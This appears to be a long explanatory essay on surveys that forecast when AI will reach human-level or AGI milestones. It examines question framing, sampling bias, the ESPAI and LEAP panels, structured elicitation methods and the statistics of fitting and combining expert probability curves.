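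Another conjecture is that people start from zero and stop too soon, which would fit the direction of the gap in both halves. Those who name years would count forward from today and stop at an early date, while those who name probabilities would count up from 0% and stop at a low probability, which implies a late date. To check, organisers could ask for the probability that the milestone will *not* have arrived by 2043. If people start from zero, that probability will be too low and the implied date too early, so the gap should shrink or reverse.

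AI Impacts also mentions the possibility that expert opinion on these dates is "undefined or unstable". If so, experts may have no settled belief for a better question to uncover. Researchers could ask the same people for a year and for a probability, some weeks apart, then show them any mismatch and let them revise their answers. This would show how many have a view they are prepared to defend.

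### Which form to trust

Nobody knows which framing is more accurate. Grace and colleagues note that earlier research on forecasting had documented the difference without giving clear guidance. Psychologists who study forecasting tend to fix the years and ask for probabilities, while earlier surveys on HLMI fixed the probabilities and asked for years. AI Impacts gives the two halves equal weight when it merges them into one curve. That is reasonable given the uncertainty, but it means that the well-known date of 2047 lies between the dates the two halves give separately, 2040 and 2057.

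Milestones that have since arrived provide only limited evidence about which framing is more accurate. The framing with earlier dates will look better on nearly every milestone if AI advances faster than most experts expected, and worse on nearly all of them if AI stalls. Thirty-two AI tasks may therefore provide little more evidence than a single observation of the general pace of progress. A fairer test would use both framings in many unrelated fields, including some where progress was slower than experts expected.

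Comparisons between surveys should use answers to the same form of question. AI Impacts did this in 2016. Earlier surveys had asked for years, and their dates for a 50% chance of something like HLMI fell between 2035 and 2050. The half of the 2016 respondents who were asked for years gave 2057. Using the combined date for both halves, 2061, would have exaggerated the difference.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

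Dropping the HLMI question's instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption delays the date. If there is a chance d of a disruption that rules out HLMI for the period in question, the unconditional median is the year in which the conditional curve reaches

0.5 / (1 − d).

If d is 10%, that is 55.6%. A straight line between the median 50% and 90% answers from the people who named years reaches 55.6% after about 24 years instead of 20.

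The instruction also leaves respondents to decide what counts as a major disruption. A world war presumably does. A treaty against the largest AI training runs would slow AI but not most of science, so two careful respondents could treat it differently. The condition is one-sided because it excludes major setbacks but allows a sudden acceleration.

The Forecasting Research Institute attaches a different condition to LEAP's AGI question, arrival before 2100. The median expert gives an 80% chance of that and a conditional median of 2050. The unconditional median is then the year when the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. Estimating that year requires assuming a shape for the curve, which is at 50% in 2050 and 100% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2062. A more natural assumption is a constant chance of about 2.2% in every year from 2026 in which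 AGI has not yet arrived. That closely matches both of the panel's answers and puts the unconditional median in 2058. So the panel's even-odds date is roughly eight to twelve years later than the 2050 a headline would quote.

FRI could avoid treating the two medians as one person's views by working out each panellist's unconditional curve before combining the curves. People who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may also give later years if they assume it does.

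A conditional median of 2050 is even compatible with a 45% chance of AGI before 2100, which would leave no unconditional median this century.

### "Never" and the year 2523

Someone who doubts that a milestone will ever arrive can answer the fixed-years question with low percentages, but the organisers then can't tell whether the remaining probability belongs to later years or to "never". The fixed-probabilities question lets people answer "never", but the meaning of that answer depends on the probability in the question. In reply to "when will it be 90% likely?", "never" means only that the person sees more than a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives. In reply to the 50% question it means more than a 50% chance, and in reply to the 10% question more than a 90% chance.

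Few respondents answered "never" in 2023. Grace and colleagues recorded each "never" as 100,000,000 years. For full automation of labor, about 390 people answered this form of the question, and AI Impacts lists their average replies as 508,000 years at 10% probability, 784,000 at 50% and 1,010,000 at 90%. These averages are what one would expect if two people answered "never" at 10%, three at 50% and four at 90%. For HLMI, the average of 457,000 years at 90% corresponds to about four "never" answers from some 860 people.

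The Cybernews poll on AGI also found little support for "never". Playtech reports that four of the 103 researchers (3.9%) thought AGI could not be achieved. That is a larger share than in the ESPAI, but four people are too few to show that the wording made the difference, and the poll used an easier milestone. Saying that AGI cannot be achieved is also a stronger claim than answering "never" when asked for the year that goes with a 90% probability.

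Very distant years are more common. In 2023, about 15% of the people who named years for full automation of labor put the 90% point at least 500 years away, in 2523 or later. It is hard to imagine evidence that would lead someone to answer 500 years rather than 300. Some of these replies probably mean "not in any future I can picture", and others may mean "never". Such replies raise the average. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean was 1,310 years and the median was 20. To find out what these people believe, organisers could offer "after 2200" and "never" as separate answers, and ask anyone who chooses "never" how sure they are.

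### Asking about the past instead

The economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated a date from their answers instead of asking for one. People should know more about the progress they have watched in their own area than about the future of all human work. AI Impacts notes that Hanson's approach suggested much longer timelines than direct questions did, and included a version of it in the 2016 ESPAI.

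If a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance in a years, and continues at the same speed, the remaining wait is

a × (1 − f) / f.

Suppose an expert says that the subfield has come 10% of the way to human level in 20 years. At that rate, the remaining 90% will take another 180 years. The estimate is very sensitive to the percentage, since an answer of 5% would imply another 380 years. Distance to human level also has no natural unit, and few people could justify answering 10% rather than 5%.

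The assumption of constant speed does even more damage. Suppose speed changes by a factor r each decade, so that the second of the two decades saw r times as much progress as the first. The total time from the start, in years, is then

10 × ln(1 + (r² − 1)/f) / ln r.

Subtracting the 20 years already past gives the remaining wait. With f still at 10%, the results are:

| Change in speed each decade | Remaining wait |
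|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | The subfield never reaches human level |
| None | 180 years |
| Rises by half | 44 years |
| Doubles | 30 years |

In the first case, progress slows so quickly that the subfield never gets beyond 28% of the distance. All four forecasts are consistent with the same report about the past, that the subfield covered 10% of the distance in 20 years.

Most ESPAI respondents said in both 2016 and 2023 that progress had accelerated. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 67% saw faster progress in the second half of their career and only 10% in the first. A straight-line extrapolation assumes constant speed, which contradicts these answers, so it probably gives dates that are too late by the respondents' own account.

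Respondents had also worked for only a short time, a median of six years in the field in 2016 and five in their own area in 2023, so a single good or bad year could change the measured speed considerably. Reaching human level in one subfield also covers only the tasks studied there, so HLMI can't arrive until the slowest subfield reaches that level and machines can do any tasks that no subfield covers.

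A better question would ask how many times faster the second half was. The ESPAI asks only which half was faster, so its answers can rule out constant speed for most respondents but can't distinguish a wait of 44 years from one of 30.

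## Choosing the experts and running the exercise

The forecast date can also depend on who answers, how long they have to think and whether they hear one another's reasons. Organisers can use a mass survey like the ESPAI, a standing panel like LEAP, or one of the structured group methods common in ecology and health research, in which a small group answers, compares reasons and answers again.

| | ESPAI, 2023 | LEAP | Delphi, IDEA or SHELF |
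|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | 2,778 AI researchers | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public | Usually one or more small groups |
| Time given | About a quarter of an hour, once | A median of 44 minutes per survey for experts, roughly every month | At least two rounds, often over days or weeks |
| Payment | $50 | About $167 per survey for experts, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations | Varies |
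| Written reasons | From a random subset | For every question | Shared with the group |
| Others' answers | Not shown | Shown when results are published | Shown before the final answer |

### Writing to every author

AI Impacts invites every author it can find an address for at a fixed set of leading venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. The early surveys covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal. That produced a list of about 20,000 researchers, of whom 15% took part. For the 2024 survey, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations, about 10% of the recipients answered, and the analysis used 1,580 responses.

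Before each survey, test respondents say aloud what they think the questions mean. Researchers on the list then get an advance notice, an invitation and several reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Reminders roughly doubled the response rate in 2022, from 8% or 9% to about 17%.

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. The same could be true of researchers who think HLMI is remote and see little point in predicting its date. AI Impacts replies that the survey's 15% response rate is normal or high for such a long list of invitees. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

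That reply shows that the survey was competently run, but a normal response rate can still hide a bias. If 15% of a population answers, their median could in principle lie anywhere between the 7.5th and the 92.5th percentile of the whole population. The size of the bias depends on who answers. Suppose researchers who expect HLMI before the published median date are k times as likely to respond as those who expect it later. The share of all invited researchers who expect it before that date is then

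1 / (1 + k).

Suppose experts who expect the milestone by the published median year are 1.5 times as likely to respond as those who expect it later. The published median is then the 40th percentile of the forecasts of everyone invited, and the median for that whole group is later. If they are three times as likely to respond, the published median is the 25th percentile.

AI Impacts has several ways of checking whether k is far from 1. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and 95% of those who answer one reach the end, so few people quit because of what they are asked. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for a date question that asked how many years it will take until machines can do an AI researcher's job.

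The organisers also looked up public details of many people who had not responded. Women took part at 66% of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the list. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier, so their lower participation makes the published date slightly too late. If they were 40% of those invited, they would be about 34% of respondents, too small a difference to move the median far.

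AI Impacts' strongest check for bias in who responded concerns risk. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, and so did the median among respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject didn't produce that figure. The check is weaker evidence about dates, because people who think little about the dangers of AI can still answer out of excitement about its progress. For dates, it would be more useful to compare people who answered at once with those who needed several reminders, because the late group is probably more like the people who never answered. AI Impacts also suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

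Even a perfect sample would show only what authors at these venues believe. AI Impacts itself describes the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

### A panel that answers every month

When the Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP in June 2025, it wanted a different population, the people a policymaker would be most likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues listed computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, using citations, top-rated conference papers, work on leading models and positions at well-known institutions. They later widened the lists and let invited experts recommend others, which added 172 names.

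LEAP's final lists had 4,013 people, not counting those who were recommended, and 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. That is less than half the ESPAI's rate in 2023, although LEAP was asking for a commitment of years. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. Of the 67 superforecasters invited, 60 took part.

Murphy and colleagues knew enough about the invited experts to compare respondents with the target group, and they found two imbalances. About 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which risk from AI is a prominent concern, compared with 14% of the target group. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of the target group. Based on these shares, people with ties to the movement took part at about 2.4 times the rate of everyone else, and lab employees at about 0.4 times the rate of other experts.

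To correct this, the researchers used raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It adjusts each person's weight until the sample matches the target on one characteristic, such as age, then does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle until all the characteristics are close to their targets. Correcting for lab employment alone would make each lab employee count 18/8 = 2.25 times. After raking, lab employees made up 16% of the weighted sample and people with ties to Effective Altruism 12%, and the main results hardly changed. Raking can't correct the results if the lab employees who joined think differently from those who declined, because it only gives more weight to the ones who joined.

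The panel's advantage over a mass survey is that its members put more effort into their answers. The median expert spends about eight minutes on each of a survey's five or six questions. Superforecasters take twice as long, with a median of 90 minutes per survey. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words, and 25% were longer than 100 words, compared with 47% for superforecasters. Even so, Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many people had misread it.

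LEAP ties some of its payments to accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best by reporting what they believe. This works for a question about the end of next year but gives people little motivation on one about 2040. The organisers therefore ask about both near and distant dates, and plan to test whether people who are accurate about near dates also hold distinctive views about distant ones.

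### Answering, comparing and answering again

Neither exercise gives people a chance to change an answer after hearing a good argument against it. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to give people that chance without the pressures of a meeting. Gordon and Helmer used it for *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), in which panels estimated when developments would occur in several fields, including automation.

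In the first round of a Delphi exercise, each expert answers alone. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary, typically the median and the range covering the middle half of the answers, often with anonymous reasons from people whose answers fell outside it. The experts answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Because the experts don't know who said what, junior researchers can contradict famous ones, who can also change their minds without embarrassment.

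Suppose five experts date a milestone at 2030, 2034, 2040, 2050 and 2090. After seeing a summary of the answers, the last expert moves to 2055, perhaps only to be less conspicuous. The range shrinks from 60 years to 25, but the median stays at 2040 and the group has learned nothing. Now suppose one expert points out that the milestone requires a product on public sale, which the experts who answered 2040 and 2050 had missed. They move to 2043 and 2052, so the median rises to 2043 because of a relevant fact. Agreement alone is therefore a poor sign that a Delphi exercise has worked, and the organisers also need to know why experts changed their dates.

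The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", has a similar structure but lets the experts talk to one another:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question and answers privately. For a date, this means the earliest plausible year, the latest plausible year, a best guess, and the probability that the true year lies between the first two.
2. *Discuss.* The group sees all the answers without names. A facilitator asks for the reasons behind the differences, settles what the question means and encourages people to share evidence.
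3. *Estimate.* Each expert gives a second private answer, with no obligation to agree.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator combines the second answers.

Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the facilitator has to convert their ranges to a common one. If B is the best guess, L the earliest year, U the latest, C the stated confidence and S the common level, the usual conversion is

B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C.

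Suppose an expert gives 2034 as the earliest year, 2055 as the latest and 2040 as the best guess, with 60% confidence in the range. The converted 80% range would be 2032 to 2060. This conversion is crude because it assumes that the range widens in proportion to confidence.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, aims for one probability curve that the whole group accepts. The experts first review a shared file of evidence. Each then privately gives a plausible range, a median that splits it into two equally likely parts, and quartiles that split each part in the same way. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows the group all the curves, and the experts discuss why they differ. They then agree on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after hearing the discussion. Nobody has to adopt that curve as a personal belief, but a forceful speaker can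 influence it more easily than they could influence a second private answer.

Experiments give some support for these methods. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that Delphi groups tended to be more accurate than ordinary meetings or the combined answers of people who had no contact with each other, but were not consistently better than other structured methods. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA with 76 people, divided into eight groups, who forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. Their answers were scored once the outcomes were known. Pooled answers almost always did better than individual ones, and discussion improved both.

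These results come from questions whose answers researchers could soon check. Many Delphi experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, which one member of a group may be able to answer, whereas nobody knows when machines will do every task. In the nearest comparison in AI, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, months of argument did little to bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement on the risk of extinction from AI.

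Discussion is more likely to help clarify what a question means. LEAP's panellists disagreed about whether the Millennium question required Clay to have awarded a prize, and a facilitator could have settled that between rounds by reading out the criteria. ESPAI respondents who read "every task" narrowly might have reconsidered if someone had mentioned surgery. Researchers could therefore use a group method to test a question before including it in a mass survey, which would also avoid relying on a dozen people to represent a whole field.

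### Whose knowledge a date needs

Few people have all the knowledge needed to forecast when AI will be able to translate Polish leases. An AI researcher can best judge how fast language models are improving. A legal translator has seen what goes wrong in a difficult lease, which the researcher probably hasn't. A superforecaster is skilled at turning both kinds of knowledge into a probability for each year, allowing for how often plans slip even when people are confident in them.

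The ESPAI relies almost entirely on AI researchers. They estimate when the work of surgeons and truck drivers will be automated, though they have mostly seen that work only from outside. They expect their own job to be among the last automated, perhaps because they see difficulties in it that they overlook in other people's work, or perhaps because they overrate their profession.

Murphy and colleagues found that differences between LEAP's four kinds of expert, including computer scientists and economists, were small and rarely statistically significant. This suggests that technical knowledge doesn't strongly affect forecasts. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed in the first three surveys, in 2025, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. In the spring of 2026, however, superforecasters gave earlier median dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour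 software tasks. Those questions were new, so the answers don't show that either group had changed its mind.

The public's forecasts differed more from the experts'. In 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. To examine whether careless answers explained such gaps, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress, so forecasting skill of that kind doesn't seem to explain the difference.

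Where researchers find their experts can matter more than the experts' discipline. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two general AI conferences. Someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to attend a conference about it, or to take a job at a company trying to build it. Agreement among groups doesn't show that any of them is accurate, since they may all have read the same news.

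### Anthropic's staff and American adults

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of adults in the United States and found them far apart. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August and weighted them to represent the country, while Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff.

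| | Anthropic staff | US adults or workers |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Share of their own current work that they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | More than half | 5% |

Anthropic staff and US adults largely agreed about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group thought that it could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian press report. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of US adults. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of adults thought that AI would never manage it, but at most 2% of staff did. Very few AI researchers in the ESPAI answer "never"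 either.

TecnoAndroid argues that if staff were more optimistic because they had access to better models, they should also have rated today's AI more highly. The inference is reasonable, but two groups can choose the same percentage for different reasons. For example, a member of the public may rely on headlines, while an engineer may draw on the past week's work. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese press report, says that staff often try unreleased models and have larger budgets for AI tools. Seeing successive models improve could convince them that progress is fast, even if they know exactly what the latest one can't do.

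The two groups also do different jobs, with a larger share of American workers doing physical or service work. TecnoAndroid's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and the regular AI users among them expected 40%. Comparing staff with these regular users therefore narrows the gap from 47 percentage points (28% to 75%) to 35. The rest must come from something else, such as different tasks within those jobs, experience inside the company or the kind of person who chooses to work there.

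Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI, and investors value AI companies largely by what they expect future systems to do. The company chose the questions, polled its own employees and published the comparison. Nothing here suggests that the staff were insincere, but people who doubted that AI would advance quickly were less likely to take a job there. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, defends the study by arguing that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If so, its employees are well placed to report what AI can already do in their work, but that doesn't establish that they can forecast 2030 well.

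### Whether anybody changed their mind

Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults about the Nobel-level discovery again in September, and NDTV reports that the share who expected it by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a five-point difference with samples this large. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result that month, which may have impressed some people.

The two surveys show only the net change. Perhaps 5% of adults switched from doubting to expecting and nobody switched the other way, or perhaps 20% switched to expecting and 15% to doubting. In the first case opinion is firm and moving slowly, and in the second about a third of the population changes its answer within weeks. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with two separate samples, or cross-sections, because they can't match people with their earlier answers.

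The comparison is harder still when the population's membership changes. For example, every researcher in a field might date HLMI at 2050. If they all say 2055 some years later, but newcomers who say 2040 now make up 60% of the field, the median will have moved ten years earlier even though nobody moved their own date earlier. This effect can occur in the ESPAI because each year's list has different authors, and the organisers added four venues in 2023. Comparing only NeurIPS and ICML authors across surveys would remove the effect of the new venues but not the effect of turnover at the old ones.

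To find out whether individual experts change their forecasts, researchers have to survey the same people again. Baobao Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019, in the survey published as *Forecasting AI Progress*. They wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI and received 84 replies. They could match 49 of these to the same person's earlier answers to the same form of the question. The group's aggregate date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076.

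Three of those 14 years may only reflect the later survey date. The first date was 46 years away, and anyone who repeated "46 years" in 2019 would have moved to 2065. The rest could be chance, since the change was not statistically significant. The 49 were also an unrepresentative group. Among the people recontacted, 14% of those who replied had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, and in 2016 respondents educated in Asia had expected much shorter waits.

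The cross-sections seemed steadier. Zhang and colleagues' method gave a date of 2058 for the 2016 answers and 2060 for their new sample of 289 researchers. But the new sample was asked about an easier milestone, covering 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task, so forecasts for the same milestone could have moved later, as they did in the matched group. The forecast for one narrower milestone, writing a bestselling novel, moved earlier, from 2059 to 2034.

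Matching has a statistical advantage that partly makes up for small numbers. If people's two answers have a correlation of ρ, then n matched people measure the average change as precisely as two separate samples of

n / (1 − ρ)

people each. With a correlation of 0.75, the 49 people would be worth two samples of 196. If their answers were so unstable that the correlation was 0.2, they would be worth only about 61.

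LEAP should provide a larger test. Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating questions in the panel's second year, which began in June 2026, and to examine changes in the whole group and in individuals. If half of the 339 experts answer the same question twice, LEAP will have about 170 matched pairs, more than three times as many as in 2019, with written reasons for both answers.

Keeping that many may be difficult. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. If each later wave also lost 4%, the twelfth would have about half as many experts as the first. Those who remain will also have seen their own scores and other panellists' forecasts, and may change their answers for reasons that don't apply to experts outside the panel.

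## Combining many answers into one forecast

Readers of a survey about dates usually see a single curve. In the ESPAI, each respondent gives three numbers about a milestone, and the analysts fit a curve to each person's numbers and then combine the curves. In a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski examined both steps in the 2023 survey. The well-known date of 2047 comes from the answers about HLMI alone. Adamczewski pooled them with the answers about FAOL, fitted and combined the curves differently, and got 2073.

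Three invented experts will serve as an illustration throughout:

| | 10% likely within | 50% likely within | 90% likely within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| Expert B | 10 years | 30 years | 80 years |
| Expert C | 40 years | 100 years | 300 years |

Survey answers need cleaning before they can be combined. Some people who were asked for a number of years wrote "2033", which Grace and colleagues changed to 10. They also dropped 117 answers where the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people had probably divided 100% among three periods instead of giving running totals. All exclusions together removed at most 8% of 17,793 answers. The HLMI date from the 2022 survey moved from 2059 to 2060 after what Grace and colleagues describe as small changes to the code and the cleaning.

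### Fitting a curve to three points

Some respondents gave probabilities and others gave years, so often no single year has a probability from everyone. A curve fitted to each respondent's answers gives a probability for every year. The curves also let analysts compare surveys from different years, since "within 20 years" meant by 2042 for people who answered in 2022 and by 2043 for those who answered in 2023.

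Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. Its density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k),

where Γ(k) × θ^k is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The scale θ stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis. The shape k determines everything else, including the ratios between the 10%, 50% and 90% years.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so an analyst can match two of an expert's points exactly but must accept the curve's value at the third. Expert C's 50% year is 2.5 times the 10% year. A gamma curve has that ratio only when k is about 2.85, and its 90% year is then about twice its 50% year. The curve through C's first two points therefore reaches 90% after about 203 years, although C said 300. Fitting the last two points instead puts the 10% year at about 19, although C said 40.

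To choose among imperfect curves, the analyst needs a measure of misfit, called a loss function. If pᵢ is the probability at one of the respondent's points and qᵢ is the fitted curve's value in the same year, two common choices are

squared error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

log loss = −Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)].

The original analysis fitted curves by minimising squared error, which depends only on the gap in percentage points. Adamczewski found a case in which a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied a 99.98% chance. This cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000, and he puts the change in the odds at a factor of 777.

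This miss looks minor under squared error. It adds about 0.01 to the total, the same amount as turning a stated 50% into 59.98%. Log loss is above zero for answers like these even when the fit is perfect, so it is fairer to compare how far each miss raises it above its minimum. The miss at the top raises it about 26 times as much as the miss in the middle.

Squared error also limits the penalty for some misses at the 10% and 90% points. Probability can't exceed 100%, so a curve that overshoots a 90% point adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the same limit applies to a curve that undershoots a 10% point. This helps explain why the curve in the worst fits passes almost exactly through two points and misses the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

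The two measures can even disagree about which curve is better. These are the two gamma curves for expert C:

| | At 40 years | At 100 years | At 300 years | Squared error | Log loss above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's own answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | – | – |
| Curve through the first two points | 10% | 50% | 98% | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| Curve through the last two points | 22% | 50% | 90% | 0.014 | 0.05 |

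The first curve is twice as good as the second by squared error, but the second is twice as good by log loss. Neither is the best gamma curve for C, which would miss all three points slightly.

Adamczewski judged that squared error gave extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. He then tried log loss, other standard distributions such as the Weibull, and "flexible" distributions of his own that pass through all three points. The mathematics behind the flexible distributions is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves. None of these alternatives changed the combined forecast much.

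He writes that he doesn't fully understand why. Averaging may be part of the reason. If 15% of the fitted curves are 10 percentage points too high in some year and the rest are right, the average for that year is only 1.5 points too high. Errors in opposite directions would also partly cancel. A bad fit matters much more when quoting an individual respondent's beliefs.

### Rules for combining the curves

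The analyst can combine curves vertically, by taking everyone's probability for a given year, or horizontally, by taking everyone's year for a given probability. Either way, the analyst could use a mean, a median or something else to combine the values.

To keep the arithmetic easy to check, we assume each expert's curve runs in straight lines from 0% today through the three points, reaching 100% twice as far from today as the 90% year. The last two columns of the table show the experts' probabilities combined vertically.

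| Years from now | A | B | C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 8% | 2% | 20% | 8% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% | 5% | 42% | 30% |
| 30 | 95% | 50% | 7.5% | 51% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 58% | 10% | 56% | 58% |
| 80 | 100% | 90% | 37% | 76% | 90% |
| 160 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 87% | 100% |

The mean is above the median until about year 33 and below it afterwards. In the early years, A is far more confident than the other two and pulls the mean up. Later, A and B are both nearly certain, and C pulls the mean down. The median doesn't depend on how far away the outlying expert is, so here it matches B's forecast.

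Adamczewski found the same crossing for all six milestones he plotted: HLMI, FAOL and the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The early part also appears in the raw answers. Among people asked for the probability of FAOL within 50 years, the mean answer was 25% and the median was 10%.

Each rule gives the three invented experts a different joint forecast:

| Rule | 10% | 50% | 90% |
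|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 4.8 years | 29 years | 200 years |
| Median | 10 years | 30 years | 80 years |
| Mean of the years | 18 years | 46 years | 133 years |
| Geometric mean of the years | 11 years | 29 years | 78 years |

Three of the four rules give almost the same 50% year, so a headline that quoted only that year would barely differ among them. But an agency that prepares for anything with a 10% chance would have to be ready in under five years under one rule and in eighteen years under another.

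A single enormous answer can distort the mean of the years. If C had answered "never" for 90%, and the analyst had recorded it as 100,000,000 years, the mean 90% year would be more than 33 million years away. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers' product) would be about 5,400 years, and the median would still be 80 years.

The median has only one row because it gives the same curve whether we combine the experts' years or their probabilities. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not looked for a proof. The proof is short for an odd number of experts with rising curves. An expert's year for probability p falls at or before year t exactly when that expert's probability for t is at least p. So more than half the years fall by t exactly when more than half the probabilities are at least p, which means the two medians describe the same curve. With an even number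 of experts, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle values, so the two results can differ slightly, though this hardly matters in a survey of hundreds.

The mean of the probabilities is the forecast of someone who picks an expert at random and believes that person completely, so it includes each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. The median is closer to the forecast of a single expert in the middle of the group. For each of the three invented experts, the time until the 90% year is between 6.7 and 8 times the time until the 10% year. The ratio is 8 on the median curve and 42 on the mean curve.

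Planners have a reason to prefer the mean, because they don't know which expert is right and the median leaves out most of that uncertainty. Adamczewski chose the median, but mainly because it conveniently works in both directions. He rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

None of these rules can produce a probability outside the range of the experts' answers. If three experts had each found separate evidence for a milestone and each said 90%, someone who knew all the evidence might reasonably say 97%. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and try the same models, so their agreement probably justifies a smaller increase.

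### Extreme answers and the geometric mean of odds

An average of probabilities hardly changes when one expert's answer goes from "unlikely" to "almost impossible". In Adamczewski's example, one of two experts says 10%. If the other's answer drops tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to such differences. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n experts' odds together and takes the nth root:

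O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The combined probability is O/(1 + O), where O is the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the odds are 0.0101 and 0.111, the square root of their product is 0.0335, and the combined probability is 3.2%. Changing the 1% forecast to 0.1% lowers the combined probability to 1.0%.

The geometric mean of odds is an improvement if the expert who wrote 0.1% had a good reason to be ten times as doubtful as someone who says 1%, because the arithmetic mean barely reflects that difference. But if the expert only meant "very unlikely" and typed a small number, a careless choice of decimal place can change the forecast substantially.

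Answers of exactly 0% or 100% cause a worse problem. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the geometric mean of the odds zero, so the combined forecast is 0% even if a thousand other people said 50%. One answer of 100% has infinite odds and forces the result to 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. For the three invented experts, the geometric mean of odds gives 75% in year 39, when A is at 99.5%. In year 40, A reaches 100% and the combined forecast jumps to 100%, although C still puts the chance at 10%.

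In the ESPAI this happens for nearly every year on the chart. Many respondents typed exactly 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves are so close to one or the other that the software rounds them to it. A computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so very high probabilities are rounded to 100% more readily than very low ones are rounded to 0%.

One fix is to winsorise the answers, replacing any probability beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. The result depends heavily on the limit. If two experts say 0% and 10%, the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% with a lower limit of 1%, 1.0% with a lower limit of 0.1%, and 0.3% with a lower limit of 0.01%. Adamczewski considered this too arbitrary for a headline figure.

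He found that for both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean of probabilities was close to the geometric mean of odds with probabilities limited to between about 10% and 90%. He finds such limits hard to defend, because half of the respondents were asked about 10% and 90%, and it would be strange to ask for those probabilities and then distrust anything beyond them. But respondents have little time to tell 1% from 0.1% in a 15-minute survey, so ignoring most of that difference may do less harm than relying on it.

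### How far each choice moved the 2023 result

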